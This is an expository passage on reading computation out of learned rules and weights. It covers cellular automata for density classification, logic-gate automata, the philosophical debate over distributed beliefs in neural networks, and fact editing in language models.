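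But these are averages, and individual rules vary widely. Rules 30 and 90 both have a lambda of 1/2, yet rule 90 has the shortcut described earlier and nobody has found one for rule 30. Langton did not expect lambda to work well for tables this small, and *A Sensitivity Analysis of Cellular Automata and Heterogeneous Topology Networks* (2024) reports that it does not seem to.

### The density classification task

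Testing whether lambda predicts computational ability requires a separate measure of that ability, and Norman Packard used a task now known as density classification. The automaton starts with a ring of cells set at random to 0 or 1, usually 149 cells because an odd number prevents ties. Every cell should end up as 1 if most cells started as 1, and as 0 if most started as 0. Each cell responds to itself and the three cells on either side, so the table has 2⁷ = 128 entries, and there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables.

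An ordinary program would count the 1s, but a cell that sees only seven cells cannot. In the obvious rule, each cell adopts the majority value among its seven. Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das measured this rule's success rate as zero in *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*. Blocks of 0s and blocks of 1s form quickly, and then neither can advance into the other. Mathematicians have proved that no two-state rule with a fixed neighbourhood can do the task perfectly for rings of every size.

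Packard searched for good tables with a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of random tables, keeps the best, and makes new ones by splicing pairs together and flipping a few entries. His evolved rules clustered near lambda values of 0.24 and 0.83, close to his estimates of the critical values, and he took this as support for Langton's proposal.

Mitchell and colleagues disputed that interpretation. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so they expected good rules to have a lambda near 1/2. A rule whose table is mostly 0s will reduce the number of 1s on some rows where 1s are in the majority, which can leave 0s in the majority instead. They also had a counterexample, the GKL rule, which Péter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin invented in the 1970s for research on reliable computation. Under this rule, a 0 becomes 1 if the first and third cells to its left are both 1, and a 1 becomes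 0 if the first and third cells to its right are both 0. The GKL rule gives the right answer on about 81% of random rows. Its lambda is exactly 1/2, where the average rule looks chaotic, but it does not behave chaotically.

Mitchell and colleagues then repeated the search 30 times. Their rules had values clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none were near Packard's two peaks. They could not explain the difference, though they suspected that his search had included mechanisms he did not report.

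Some of the clustering near 1/2 would have happened anyway, because most possible tables contain about as many 1s as 0s. The population drifted towards 1/2 even when Mitchell and colleagues chose the survivors at random. The argument from symmetry is therefore better evidence than the clustering. It shows that the best lambda depends on the task, but it does not refute Langton's idea as applied to universal computation, which is a different kind of ability.

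Crutchfield and colleagues later ran a similar search 300 times. Each run lasted 100 generations, with 100 tables per generation, and every run arrived at one of three strategies. The success rates below are for one rule using each strategy, tested on rows in which each cell was set to 0 or 1 at random. Such rows have nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s, which makes them the hardest to classify.

| Strategy | Runs | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
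|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always give the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expand a large block | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Particles | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-expanding rule turns the whole ring to 1s unless the ring contains a run of at least eight 0s, in which case it turns the whole ring to 0s. Such runs are more common when 0s are in the majority, so the rule is more accurate than guessing on a ring of 149 cells. On a much longer ring, such runs usually occur by chance whichever state is in the majority, so the advantage disappears.

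The particle rule loses much less accuracy on longer rings. Here is its entire stored state, with four table entries to each hexadecimal digit:

```
0504058605000F77037755877BFFB77F
```

A reader can see that 63 of the 128 entries in this line are 1s, so lambda is 0.49. The first entry, for seven 0s, is 0, and the last, for seven 1s, is 1, so the ring will stay in either final state, all 0s or all 1s, once it gets there. The block-expanding rule's lambda is 0.57, and someone who knew the task might guess from this that it favours 1s. But it is hard to see anything in these digits that explains why the particle rule does better.

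### Domains and particles

Crutchfield and colleagues found the explanation by examining the automaton's states as it ran. Their method, which Crutchfield had developed with James Hanson, begins by identifying domains. A domain is a region with a regular pattern that the rule always turns into the same kind of pattern. The particle rule has three domains: all 0s (drawn as white), all 1s (black), and a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s. A filter then blanks out every cell in each row that belongs to a domain, leaving only the boundaries. Crutchfield and colleagues call a boundary a particle if it stays narrow and moves at a constant speed.

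| Particle | Domain on its left | Domain on its right | Movement per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| β | black | white | none |
| γ | white | checkerboard | 1 cell left |
| μ | checkerboard | black | 1 cell right |
| δ | checkerboard | white | 3 cells left |
| η | black | checkerboard | 3 cells right |

A boundary with white on its left and black on its right immediately splits into two others, γ and μ, with a growing checkerboard between them.

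Suppose a ring of 149 cells has settled into one black block of 60 cells and one white block of 89. A stationary β sits at one end of the black block. At the other end, γ moves into the white block and μ moves into the black one, and a checkerboard grows between them. After 60 updates μ has crossed the whole black block and collides with β. The black block is now gone, so the checkerboard borders on white, and that boundary is a δ. The δ moves left at three cells per update, while γ moves left at only one. After another 60 updates δ reaches γ, and the checkerboard vanishes.

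| Updates | Black cells | Checkerboard cells | White cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 89 |
| 30 | 30 | 60 | 59 |
| 60 | 0 | 120 | 29 |
| 90 | 0 | 60 | 89 |
| 120 | 0 | 0 | 149 |

The ring ends up white, which is correct. If the black block had been larger, γ would have reached β first. That collision produces η, which follows μ and turns the ring black. The automaton compares the lengths of the two blocks by which collision happens first, although each cell's update depends on no more than seven cells.

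This account also explains many of the rule's mistakes. In one run the starting row was 48% black, but after eight updates the black blocks covered 65 cells and the white blocks 44. The particle interactions then gave the correct result for those blocks, which no longer reflected the original majority. Another evolved rule uses similar particles with unequal speeds, and Crutchfield and colleagues show it getting a row wrong because those speeds favored 64 white cells over 85 black ones. Hordijk and colleagues built a model that tracks particles instead of cells, and its predictions of how often evolved rules succeed were close to the measured rates.

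Once the domains are known, a reader can confirm some of this from the table. The entry for 0101010 is 0 and the entry for 1010101 is 1, so every cell in a checkerboard flips at every update and the pattern survives. Eight more entries are enough to confirm that β stays where it is. But Crutchfield and colleagues found the domains by looking at pictures of runs, and someone who had seen only the table would have no reason to pick out those ten entries.

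### Compressing the rule table

In 2008 Marques-Pita and Rocha, in *Conceptual Structure in Cellular Automata*, worked on the tables themselves. Their program merges entries into schemata, patterns in which the symbol # marks a cell that makes no difference. A schema with four such wildcards covers 16 entries. It is only necessary to list the schemata that change a cell, because in every other case the cell stays as it is. The 128 entries of the GKL rule then reduce to two lines:

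| Change | Three cells to the left | Cell | Three cells to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 becomes 1 | 1 # 1 | 0 | # # # |
| 1 becomes 0 | # # # | 1 | 0 # 0 |

Reversing the order of the cells and swapping 0s and 1s turns either line into the other. Marques-Pita and Rocha call rules with this property process-symmetric, and six of the nine best known rules for the task had it. The other three came from evolutionary searches that altered tables entry by entry.

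A process-symmetric rule must succeed equally often whichever state is in the majority, because reversing a starting row and swapping its 0s and 1s has the same effect on every later row. This can be predicted without running the rule, and it holds across all 2¹⁴⁹ starting rows. Rules without the symmetry can be more accurate for one majority than the other. A particle rule that differs from the one above in only two entries was right 84% of the time when 0s were in the majority and 70% when 1s were.

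The schemata also made the search for new rules much smaller. Marques-Pita and Rocha considered only process-symmetric rules built from schemata with four wildcards, which left about three billion candidates instead of 2¹²⁸. An evolutionary search among these found a rule that succeeds 84.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the best process-symmetric rule known before. They then took the best known rule of any kind, which is not process-symmetric and succeeds about 86% of the time. They removed the 12 entries that broke the symmetry and tried all 4,096 ways of restoring some of them along with their mirror images. The best symmetric rule this produced succeeds about 85% of the time.

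They still had to simulate every candidate to find out how well it did, and some results would have been hard to guess. When they kept the record rule's schemata for turning 1s into 0s and replaced the others with mirror images, the success rate was 73%. When they did the reverse, it was 47%. The GKL rule is an even clearer case. Its two lines are easy to memorise, but it is hard to tell from them that the rule is good at finding majorities, which its inventors were not trying to make it do.

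*How local rules generate emergent structure in cellular automata* (Pita, 2026) uses schemata to derive a domain from the rule table. Its example is rule 18, whose rows look random. Earlier researchers had studied runs of the rule and found that in most regions every second cell is 0, while the cells between can be 0 or 1. Rule 18 gives a 1 only for the neighbourhoods 100 and 001, which is enough to explain why this pattern lasts. A cell that can be either value has a 0 on each side, so it becomes 0. A cell that must be 0 becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1, and otherwise stays 0, so it can now be either value. The two kinds of cell therefore swap places at every update. Inside such a region, rule 18 gives the same results as the hat rule.

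Pita's method generalises this reasoning by looking for neighbouring cells that update independently. Two neighbours share two inputs, but under rule 18 a cell that is 1 becomes 0 whatever is next to it, so if both neighbours are 1, neither update depends on the other cell. Pita checks all 16 possible groups of four cells, because four cells determine the next values of the middle two. For rule 18, 5 of the groups guarantee this independence. For rule 30, whose rows also look random, none do, and nobody has broken its rows down into domains and particles.

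The 256 elementary rules reduce to 88 if mirror images and swaps of 0 and 1 count as the same rule. Across these 88, Pita compared the number of independent groups in the table with the share of neighbouring pairs that were independent in simulations. The rank correlation was 0.89, but this is partly guaranteed because both figures use the same list of groups. A rule with no independent groups must score zero in the simulations, and a rule for which all 16 are independent must score 100%. For the remaining rules, the table shows which groups are independent but not how often they occur, and for four rules with at least two such groups, they never occurred. Rule 110 also scores zero, although its gliders travel across a regular background, so the method does not detect the feature that makes the rule interesting.

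### Whether particles are representations

Crutchfield and colleagues make a fairly specific claim when they say that particles carry information. In the example above, δ appears only because the black block ran out first, so its presence indicates that the white block was larger, and the rest of the run depends on it. A particle's position can also carry information. If a white island of W cells lies beside a black island of B cells, with a β at each outer end, the collisions end by creating a new β. It lies 2(B − W) cells to the right of where the islands met, and later collisions depend on its position. This is close to what Newell and Simon meant by designation.

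Rocha and Hordijk (2005), in *Material Representations*, deny that particles are representations. They follow the theoretical biologist Howard Pattee, who thought that anyone puzzled about how symbols get their meaning should first ask how molecules become messages in cells. Their model of a representation is DNA, which reacts very little with the rest of the cell's chemistry. A cell can therefore keep a gene for a long time, read it when it needs the protein, and still have it afterwards. It can also copy the gene without making the protein.

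They derive three requirements from this. Representations need an inert memory that the system can copy and rearrange without acting on its content, and a code that turns this memory into active structures. A selection process must also favour the representations that lead to success.

Rocha and Hordijk accept that the evolved automata meet the last two requirements, because the collisions work as a code that turns particles into a final row and the genetic algorithm selects among automata. But a particle affects the outcome only by colliding, which usually destroys it, and the automaton cannot copy a particle without setting off its effects. The outcome also depends on when particles meet, which Rocha and Hordijk compare to a world where 2 + 2 makes 4 only if the two 2s arrive at the right time.

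They looked for a better case by evolving rules for a harder task. The ring had two halves, and every cell was supposed to end up as 1 only if 1s were the majority in both. The best rule succeeded 83.9% of the time. It had a fourth domain, a repeating 110, whose boundaries with black and white regions are stationary. One half of the ring could therefore hold an intermediate result until a particle arrived from the other half. This is much more like memory, but the arriving particle still destroys the stored pattern it "reads".

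The objection about timing seems weaker than the one about storage. The automaton measures the blocks by the arrival times of γ and μ, so changing those times would naturally change the answer. The objection about storage sets a requirement that automata can meet, since von Neumann's tape can be copied without being decoded, although a designer had to put it there. In the evolution experiments, the closest thing to DNA is the rule table. The genetic algorithm copies and splices tables as strings of bits, and the automaton turns them into behaviour. By Rocha and Hordijk's standard, the stored state is therefore a better candidate for a representation than the particles, even though the particles are much easier to interpret.

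In his 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked the more basic question of whether such higher-level objects exist at all. His main example was the Game of Life, in which a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four updates. Nothing actually moves, since each cell only switches on or off.

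Dennett argued that gliders are real patterns because people can predict the grid with far less work by thinking in terms of gliders than by computing every cell. Their predictions will sometimes be wrong, for example when stray cells get in a glider's way, but the reduction in work can be worth the errors. He imagined a huge Life pattern that simulates a chess computer. Someone who knew this could often predict what the pattern would do next by looking for a good chess move, without considering any cells.

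By Dennett's standard, the particles in the density task are real, because Hordijk and colleagues used them to predict success rates. But a pattern can be real in this sense without being a symbol. A lone glider on an empty grid, for example, is easy to predict but does not stand for anything. Dennett's test therefore supports describing an automaton in terms of particles, but it does not answer Rocha and Hordijk's objection.

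### Learned rules made of logic gates

Researchers can also design training to produce a rule in a more readable form, instead of analysing a table afterwards. In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata* (2025), Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues trained automata in which every cell runs the same circuit of logic gates. Each gate has two inputs, and the wiring is fixed. Training determines only which of the 16 possible logical operations each gate performs.

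The usual training methods make many small adjustments, which is impossible if a gate must be either "and" or "or". During training, each gate is therefore a weighted mixture of all 16 operations, and inputs can be fractions. For example, "and" becomes a × b, and "exclusive or" becomes a + b − 2ab. Both formulas give the normal answers when a and b are 0 or 1. After training, each gate keeps only the operation with the largest weight, which leaves an ordinary digital circuit.

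Miotti and colleagues first trained a circuit on the Game of Life, using all 512 possible neighbourhoods. The circuit got every one right, so it computes the rule. Of its 3,199 gates, 336 did something other than pass an input along. Each of those gates is a familiar operation with an exact meaning, but the 336 together are much harder to understand than the single sentence that defines Life, so a circuit made of readable parts can still be a poor explanation. Gilpin's network for the same rule needed only seven hidden units because they counted live neighbours.

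The next task had a much simpler solution. The cells started in random states and had 20 updates to form a checkerboard of two-by-two squares on a 16-by-16 grid. Each cell could store eight bits, and the training procedure scored only the final picture, not the steps leading to it. The learned circuit had 22 active gates. Miotti and colleagues removed those with no connection to the output, which left five, few enough for a person to work through by hand.

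Even so, they discovered the circuit's most interesting properties by running it. The pattern spread from the bottom left to the top right, although nothing in the design favoured a direction. It also formed correctly on a larger grid, and it repaired itself after the researchers disabled a block of cells and later switched them back on. A careful reader might be able to derive these properties from the circuit's five gates, but would first have to think of looking for them.

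More complicated pictures needed larger circuits. A grid of coloured stripes took 465 active gates, and the outline of a lizard took 577. Miotti and colleagues suggest that circuit size naturally matches the complexity of the pattern, which is plausible but rests on only three pictures. They also report that training becomes unstable on harder tasks. *A Framework Based on Graph Cellular Automata for Similarity Evaluation* (2025), which adapts the method to street networks and other urban data, notes that the original version mainly suits regular grids, that its inputs and outputs must lie between 0 and 1, and that logic gates are awkward for even basic arithmetic.

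## Whether a network stores separate beliefs in its weights

The learned circuits of Miotti and colleagues store rules for drawing a pattern, while other networks store facts, such as that dogs have fur. People can often learn or forget one fact without changing the rest of what they know. A network may not be able to do this if every weight helps to store many facts. Philosophers argued about this in the 1990s, using networks with a few dozen weights. The question came up again in the early 2020s, when researchers began to edit single facts in language models.

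### Propositional modularity

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, begin with what people ordinarily assume about beliefs. They call this cluster of assumptions propositional modularity. It has three parts:

- Beliefs have meanings, and people predict one another's behaviour from those meanings.
- Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else.
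- Beliefs are causes, and on a given occasion one belief may act while another does nothing.

The third part matters most for the argument. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes the hotel is closed for the season and the train is out of service. If Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying, he may have used his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Ordinary people assume that one of these answers is correct, even if nobody can find out which.

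Most earlier models of memory store beliefs separately. In a semantic network, for example, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, or check whether a particular search through memory reached that node.

### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network that seemed to have no such parts. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 weights and biases in all. Its input was a sentence in code, with eight digits for the animal and eight for the property:

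| Sentence | Animal | Property | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have scales | 11110000 | 00110000 | true |
| Fish have legs | 11110000 | 00111100 | false |
| Dogs have scales | 11000011 | 00110000 | false |

Training on 16 sentences like these continued until the network's output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave sensible outputs for sentences outside the training set, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false.

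Network B had the same design as network A and was trained on the same sentences plus one more true one, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the extra fact would be an extra node. When Ramsey and colleagues compared the weights of A and B, they found many differences spread throughout the network, but none they could identify as the belief that fish have eggs. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether that belief played a part when the network answered some other question.

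Ramsey and colleagues drew a second conclusion from the same comparison. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, and so would countless others with slightly different training sets. But they could find nothing that these networks have in common in their units and weights. We ordinarily treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group we can generalise about, whereas the networks that "believe" it seemed to be a jumble.

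Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the main argument in four steps, roughly as follows:

1. The network has no separate, identifiable parts that represent individual propositions.
2. So the representation of a particular proposition cannot be a cause of what the network does.
3. Common-sense psychology implies that particular beliefs are causes on particular occasions.
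4. So if the best models of human thought are networks of this kind, common-sense psychology is false.

The conclusion depends on human memory working like Network A, which Ramsey and colleagues did not try to show. They limited the claim to networks that meet three conditions: the weights store information in a distributed way, the individual hidden units have no obvious meaning, and the network is a theory of thought itself. A network that only describes how the brain implements a more traditional psychology would not give a reason to deny that beliefs exist. Ramsey and colleagues pointed out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the argument in reverse, as a reason to reject such networks as models of the mind.

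Ramsey and colleagues also argued that if common-sense psychology is false, beliefs do not exist. This step needs more support, because a theory can be badly wrong about something real, as ancient astronomy was about the planets. Other failed theories described things that did not exist, such as caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that no general test separates the two kinds of case, but they thought beliefs would turn out to be more like caloric. Stich later gave up this step in *Do True Believers Exist?*. He came to think that "beliefs do not exist" is probably neither true nor false, because no correct theory of reference settles such cases.

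### What the comparison of weights shows

The widespread differences between A and B that Step 1 relies on are weak evidence of how B stores the seventeenth sentence. Two networks trained on the same 16 sentences from different random starting weights would probably also differ almost everywhere, if only because hidden units can swap places without affecting the output.

The codes also allow a shortcut, since one rule gives all 17 answers. A sentence about fish is true if its property code has fewer than four 1s, and a sentence about dogs or cats is true if its property code has at least four. The third digit of the animal code identifies fish, because it is 1 only for them. The property codes for scales, fins and gills contain two 1s, the code for eggs contains three, and the codes for fur, paws, legs and fleas contain four or more. The rule is a version of exclusive or, so two hidden units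 are enough to compute it. It also gives the network's answers about whether cats have legs and scales.

Training may not have found this rule, but a network that used it would have accepted "Fish have eggs" before anyone added that sentence, and it would not need separate beliefs to do the task. Many of the facts people remember do not follow from such a rule. Henry cannot work out where his keys are from a rule about refrigerators, for example, so a network that learned such facts would have to store something about each one. Networks A and B are therefore poor evidence about how a network would store them.

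### Beliefs as patterns of activity

Some critics suggested that a belief could be the distinct pattern of activity that a sentence produces across Network A's four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues replied that a belief lasts for years, even while a person is asleep, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that sentence. Other critics suggested that the belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues agreed that dispositions last, but denied that they are separate causes. The same weights produce all of them, so it is hard to see how Clouseau's disposition about the train could have an effect while his disposition about the hotel had none.

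The philosopher Andy Clark appealed to cluster analysis, which groups inputs by how similar their patterns of hidden activity are. The standard example was NETtalk, a network from 1987 that learned to turn English spelling into speech sounds. When Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg grouped its hidden patterns, vowels separated from consonants, although nobody had taught the network that distinction. They repeated this with three networks that started from different random weights and ended up with completely different weights, and the groupings were much the same.

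This is a good answer to the second conclusion of Ramsey and colleagues, because it shows that networks with very different weights can share a property that helps explain them. It is a weaker answer to step 1, because a cluster for vowels is closer to a concept than to a belief such as "dogs have fur", and an observer has to run the network on many inputs to find it. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, questioned what such clusters show, even about concepts. Steven Finch and Nick Chater had found linguistically meaningful categories by analysing the statistics of text, so some clusters may reflect patterns in the data more than anything special about the network.

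Clark also proposed a way to identify which belief caused an action without finding it in the network. If someone sees a car crash and phones for help, the belief that there was a crash is a cause because the person would not have phoned without it. The belief that cats have fur is not a cause, because the person would have phoned anyway. Clark thus denies step 2. Stich replied that the test fails when a person has another reason that could have led to the same result. Suppose Clouseau relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. The test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

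In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark abandons the search for a separate inner item. Clark thinks it unrealistic to expect a region of one network's activity to stand for an everyday belief. On this view, to say that somebody believes something is to describe the skills of the whole person, which may depend on many specialised networks. Step 3 therefore sets the wrong requirement, since the common-sense idea of belief never implied that a belief was a part of the brain. But someone reading the weights would then have no particular place to look for a belief.

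### Distributed but separable

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, argued against step 2. They thought Ramsey and colleagues had tacitly assumed that if one set of weights encodes several propositions, then whenever one proposition is active, all of them are. They offered their own network as a counterexample. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread out.

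A network with only four weights is enough to show how this can happen. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results, and a total of 1 means "true" while −1 means "false". Suppose it must accept sentence A, with the code 1, 1, 1, 1, reject sentence B, with the code 1, −1, 1, −1, and accept sentence C, with the code 1, 1, −1, −1. To store a sentence, we multiply its code by the correct answer, divide by 4, and add the result to the weights:

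| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A (true) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| From B (false) | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| From C (true) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| **Stored weights** | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| From D (true, added later) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| **New stored weights** | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Every sentence affects every weight, so the storage is fully distributed. But when the input is A, the row for A contributes 1 to the total and the other rows contribute 0. Adding D, whose code is 1, −1, −1, 1, changes all four weights, but the answers for A, B and C stay the same. We can therefore add beliefs one at a time and tell which one produced an answer.

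A defender of the original argument could reply that the rows are separate only in the table. The network stores the totals, and many other sets of rows would give the same totals. A reader needs to know the codes to recover these particular rows.

The example also depends on the codes being orthogonal, which means that they do not interfere with one another. Four weights have room for only four such codes. Orthogonal codes also prevent generalisation. Before we added D, the network's total for D was exactly 0, which is neither true nor false. In Network A, by contrast, the codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" agree in 12 of their 16 digits. Such overlap lets a network guess about cats from what it has learned about dogs, but it also means that changing one fact can affect the other.

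Smolensky's 1995 reply defines what a network believes by the geometry of its weight vector. A list of four weights is a point in a four-dimensional space. The total for sentence A is positive on one side of a boundary in this space and negative on the other, and a network believes A if its point lies on the positive side. The network's point started exactly on D's boundary, and adding D moved it to the positive side in a direction parallel to the other three boundaries. All networks of this design that believe A lie on the same side of A's boundary, however much their individual weights differ, which contradicts the claim that they are a jumble.

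Ramsey and colleagues could fairly say that this is the disposition reply in geometrical form, since being on the positive side of A's boundary means only that the network would answer "true" to A. Hidden layers also make the regions much more complicated. The obvious way to check which side the weights are on is to multiply them by A's code, which is what the network does when it runs on A. The definition therefore makes belief a property of the stored state but doesn't give a general way to read the belief from that state.

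Egan accepts step 1 for many networks but denies that step 2 follows from it, because a cause need not be a separate part at every level of description. Geneticists correctly say that a particular gene causes sickle cell anaemia, even if biochemistry has no use for the complicated structure that makes up the gene. She also thinks that Ramsey and colleagues overstated how separate beliefs are, since even by common-sense standards a change to one belief should change some others. For example, if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can ring him.

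The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another reply, which is that feedforward networks like A and B are too weak to explain basic features of thought such as short-term memory. If so, their lack of beliefs proves little about more capable networks. A language model is a better test case because it holds many facts and can also use new ones from its prompt.

### Locating and editing facts in language models

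In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues tried to find where the language model GPT-2 XL stored individual facts. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the activations for "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered correctly, and copied back activations from the normal run a few at a time. If this restored "Seattle", the copied activations must have carried information needed to produce the answer. The strongest effects came from MLP layers around the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

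Meng and colleagues then edited one of these layers. They treated its weight matrix as a memory like the four-weight network, in which a pattern representing the subject retrieves a pattern representing facts about it. Their method, ROME, adds one more row to the sum, chosen to disturb the existing contents as little as possible. After one edit, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when prompts were worded differently. A later version edited thousands of facts at once.

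In 2023 Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues weakened what had looked like strong evidence that facts are stored in particular places. They compared the tracing and editing results fact by fact. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits should work best there, but they found almost no relationship between the two. The choice of layer greatly affected whether an edit succeeded, but the tracing results for a fact barely helped predict which layer would be best for editing it. Edits often worked well in layers where tracing had found little.

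One possible reason is that a transformer's layers add their outputs together, so a new row in one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions. An edited model may output "Rome" while the weights that used to produce "Paris" are still there. A successful edit therefore shows that editing can write a fact at a certain place, but it doesn't show whether the model had stored the old fact there.

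Editing allows a version of Clark's test, since researchers can change a fact and see whether an answer changes. Stich's objection also applies, because if the answer stays the same after the edit, the model may have had a second way to produce it.

### Side effects

An ideal edit would change a fact and its consequences. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then it is in Italy, and a visitor from Paris has to travel to see it. In 2023 Roi Cohen, Mor Geva and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for such consequences, and the editing methods often failed to produce them. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. A user can add or delete that statement without changing anything else, so the clearest example of a separate belief in a language model may be outside its weights.

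A network's weights sometimes store in separate parts what people would regard as one belief. In 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues asked GPT-4 about many celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts stated in one direction, and those models could not answer questions that reversed them. A person who knows one of these facts usually knows the other.

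Other edits also change facts they were meant to leave alone. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the same kind of sum as in the four-weight example. If the patterns for two subjects overlap instead of being orthogonal, an edit to one adds an unwanted amount to the other, and these amounts build up over many edits. Hu and colleagues measured a range of language models and found such overlap in all of them, which suggests that facts in real models are only partly separable.

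*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the damage by changing the weights only in directions that are nearly orthogonal to a large sample of facts that should stay the same. This made several existing methods considerably better at long series of edits. It works because the overlap is incomplete, so there are some directions that the sampled facts hardly use. The method protects facts statistically, as a group, without having to locate any one of them.

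*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studied the side effects of editing facts in small transformers, using facts that the researchers had invented and therefore knew exactly. The facts described people arranged in rings, and after training, the networks' activations for these people also formed rings. Editing one person's position distorted the whole ring and caused the network to make mistakes about other people. The ring had also allowed the network to infer facts absent from its training data, so the same structure both supported generalisation and spread the damage. Nishi and colleagues found similar distortions in pretrained language models.

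Edits also succeed less often than earlier tests suggested. Those tests often fed the model the correct beginning of an answer while checking the rest, so an early mistake could not lead to others. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) removed this help and had the models produce the whole answer themselves. Single edits then succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. After 1,000 edits in a row, the methods failed almost completely.

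Researchers can trace a language model's recall of a fact to some layers more than others, and can sometimes change that fact with little effect on the rest. This counts against the view of Ramsey and colleagues that it is senseless to ask which stored proposition is active in a distributed network. But nothing in the editing results suggests that language models store facts as a semantic network does, where a node can be removed cleanly. The four-weight network proves only that a network can have both distributed storage and separate beliefs, and Networks A and B show at most that a network can answer questions correctly without separate beliefs. How closely a large model resembles either kind of network depends on how much its patterns overlap, which researchers have to measure.

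Editing is also a limited way to read weights. Researchers start with a fact they can already state, then run the model on sentences about it to find the pattern that represents the fact's subject. None of these methods produces a list of the model's beliefs from the weights alone.

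## Reading trained weights by analysis

Some researchers start from the trained weights instead of a known fact and try to work out what a network has learned, including things nobody thought to ask about. Most of their methods still run the network on inputs to find or check an interpretation.

### Early attempts

In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Its input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", and its output was everyone who fitted, in this case Jennifer and Margaret. Each of the 24 people had a separate input unit, and these fed six hidden units. When Hinton displayed the weights between them, he found that some hidden units had learned categories nobody had given the network. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch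 of the family.

Hinton could read these weights because each one was connected to a unit that stood for a named person. To read a weight between two hidden layers, someone must first work out what the units it connects do.

In 1990 Stephen Hanson and David Burr argued that networks are distinctive because researchers can use them to study how learning and representation affect each other. To show this, they analysed several networks that were large for the time. Other researchers wanted something more like a program and tried to turn trained networks into rules.

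Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik read trained weights by looking for groups of similar values. Suppose a unit has weights of 6.1, 5.9, 6.0 and 0.2 on inputs A, B, C and D, which are each 0 or 1, and a bias of −9. Whatever the value of D, the unit's total is positive only when at least two of A, B and C are 1, so the unit follows the rule "at least two of A, B and C". The method works when units are nearly always fully on or fully off and the weights fall into such groups. Towell and Shavlik's networks were favourable cases because they built each one from hand-written rules and then corrected it by training, so the hidden units had names from the start.

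Mark Craven and Shavlik later wrote Trepan, a program that does not use the weights. It collects a network's outputs for many inputs and builds a decision tree that gives similar outputs. The tree can be useful, but it is not evidence of how the weights produce the network's outputs.

### What an attention head looks for and what it adds

A language model's first and last weights can also be labeled, because its inputs and outputs are tokens. The clearest results concern attention layers, which consist of several heads working in parallel. Each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly the current token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The value and output matrices determine what the head then adds to the current token's list of numbers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the first pair the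 query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit.

Here is a head small enough to work through by hand. The model has three tokens and represents each by two numbers: an opening bracket is (1, 0), the letter x is (0, 1), and a closing bracket is (−1, 0). The head's query is twice the current token's second number, and its key is three times the other token's first number. The attention score is the query times the key, so we can multiply the weights once and get the scores for every pair of tokens:

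| Current token | Score for an opening bracket | Score for x | Score for a closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening bracket | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Closing bracket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head therefore attends from an x mainly to an opening bracket. If the text so far is an opening bracket followed by an x, the scores at x are 6 for the bracket and 0 for x itself, which attention converts into shares of 99.8% and 0.2%.

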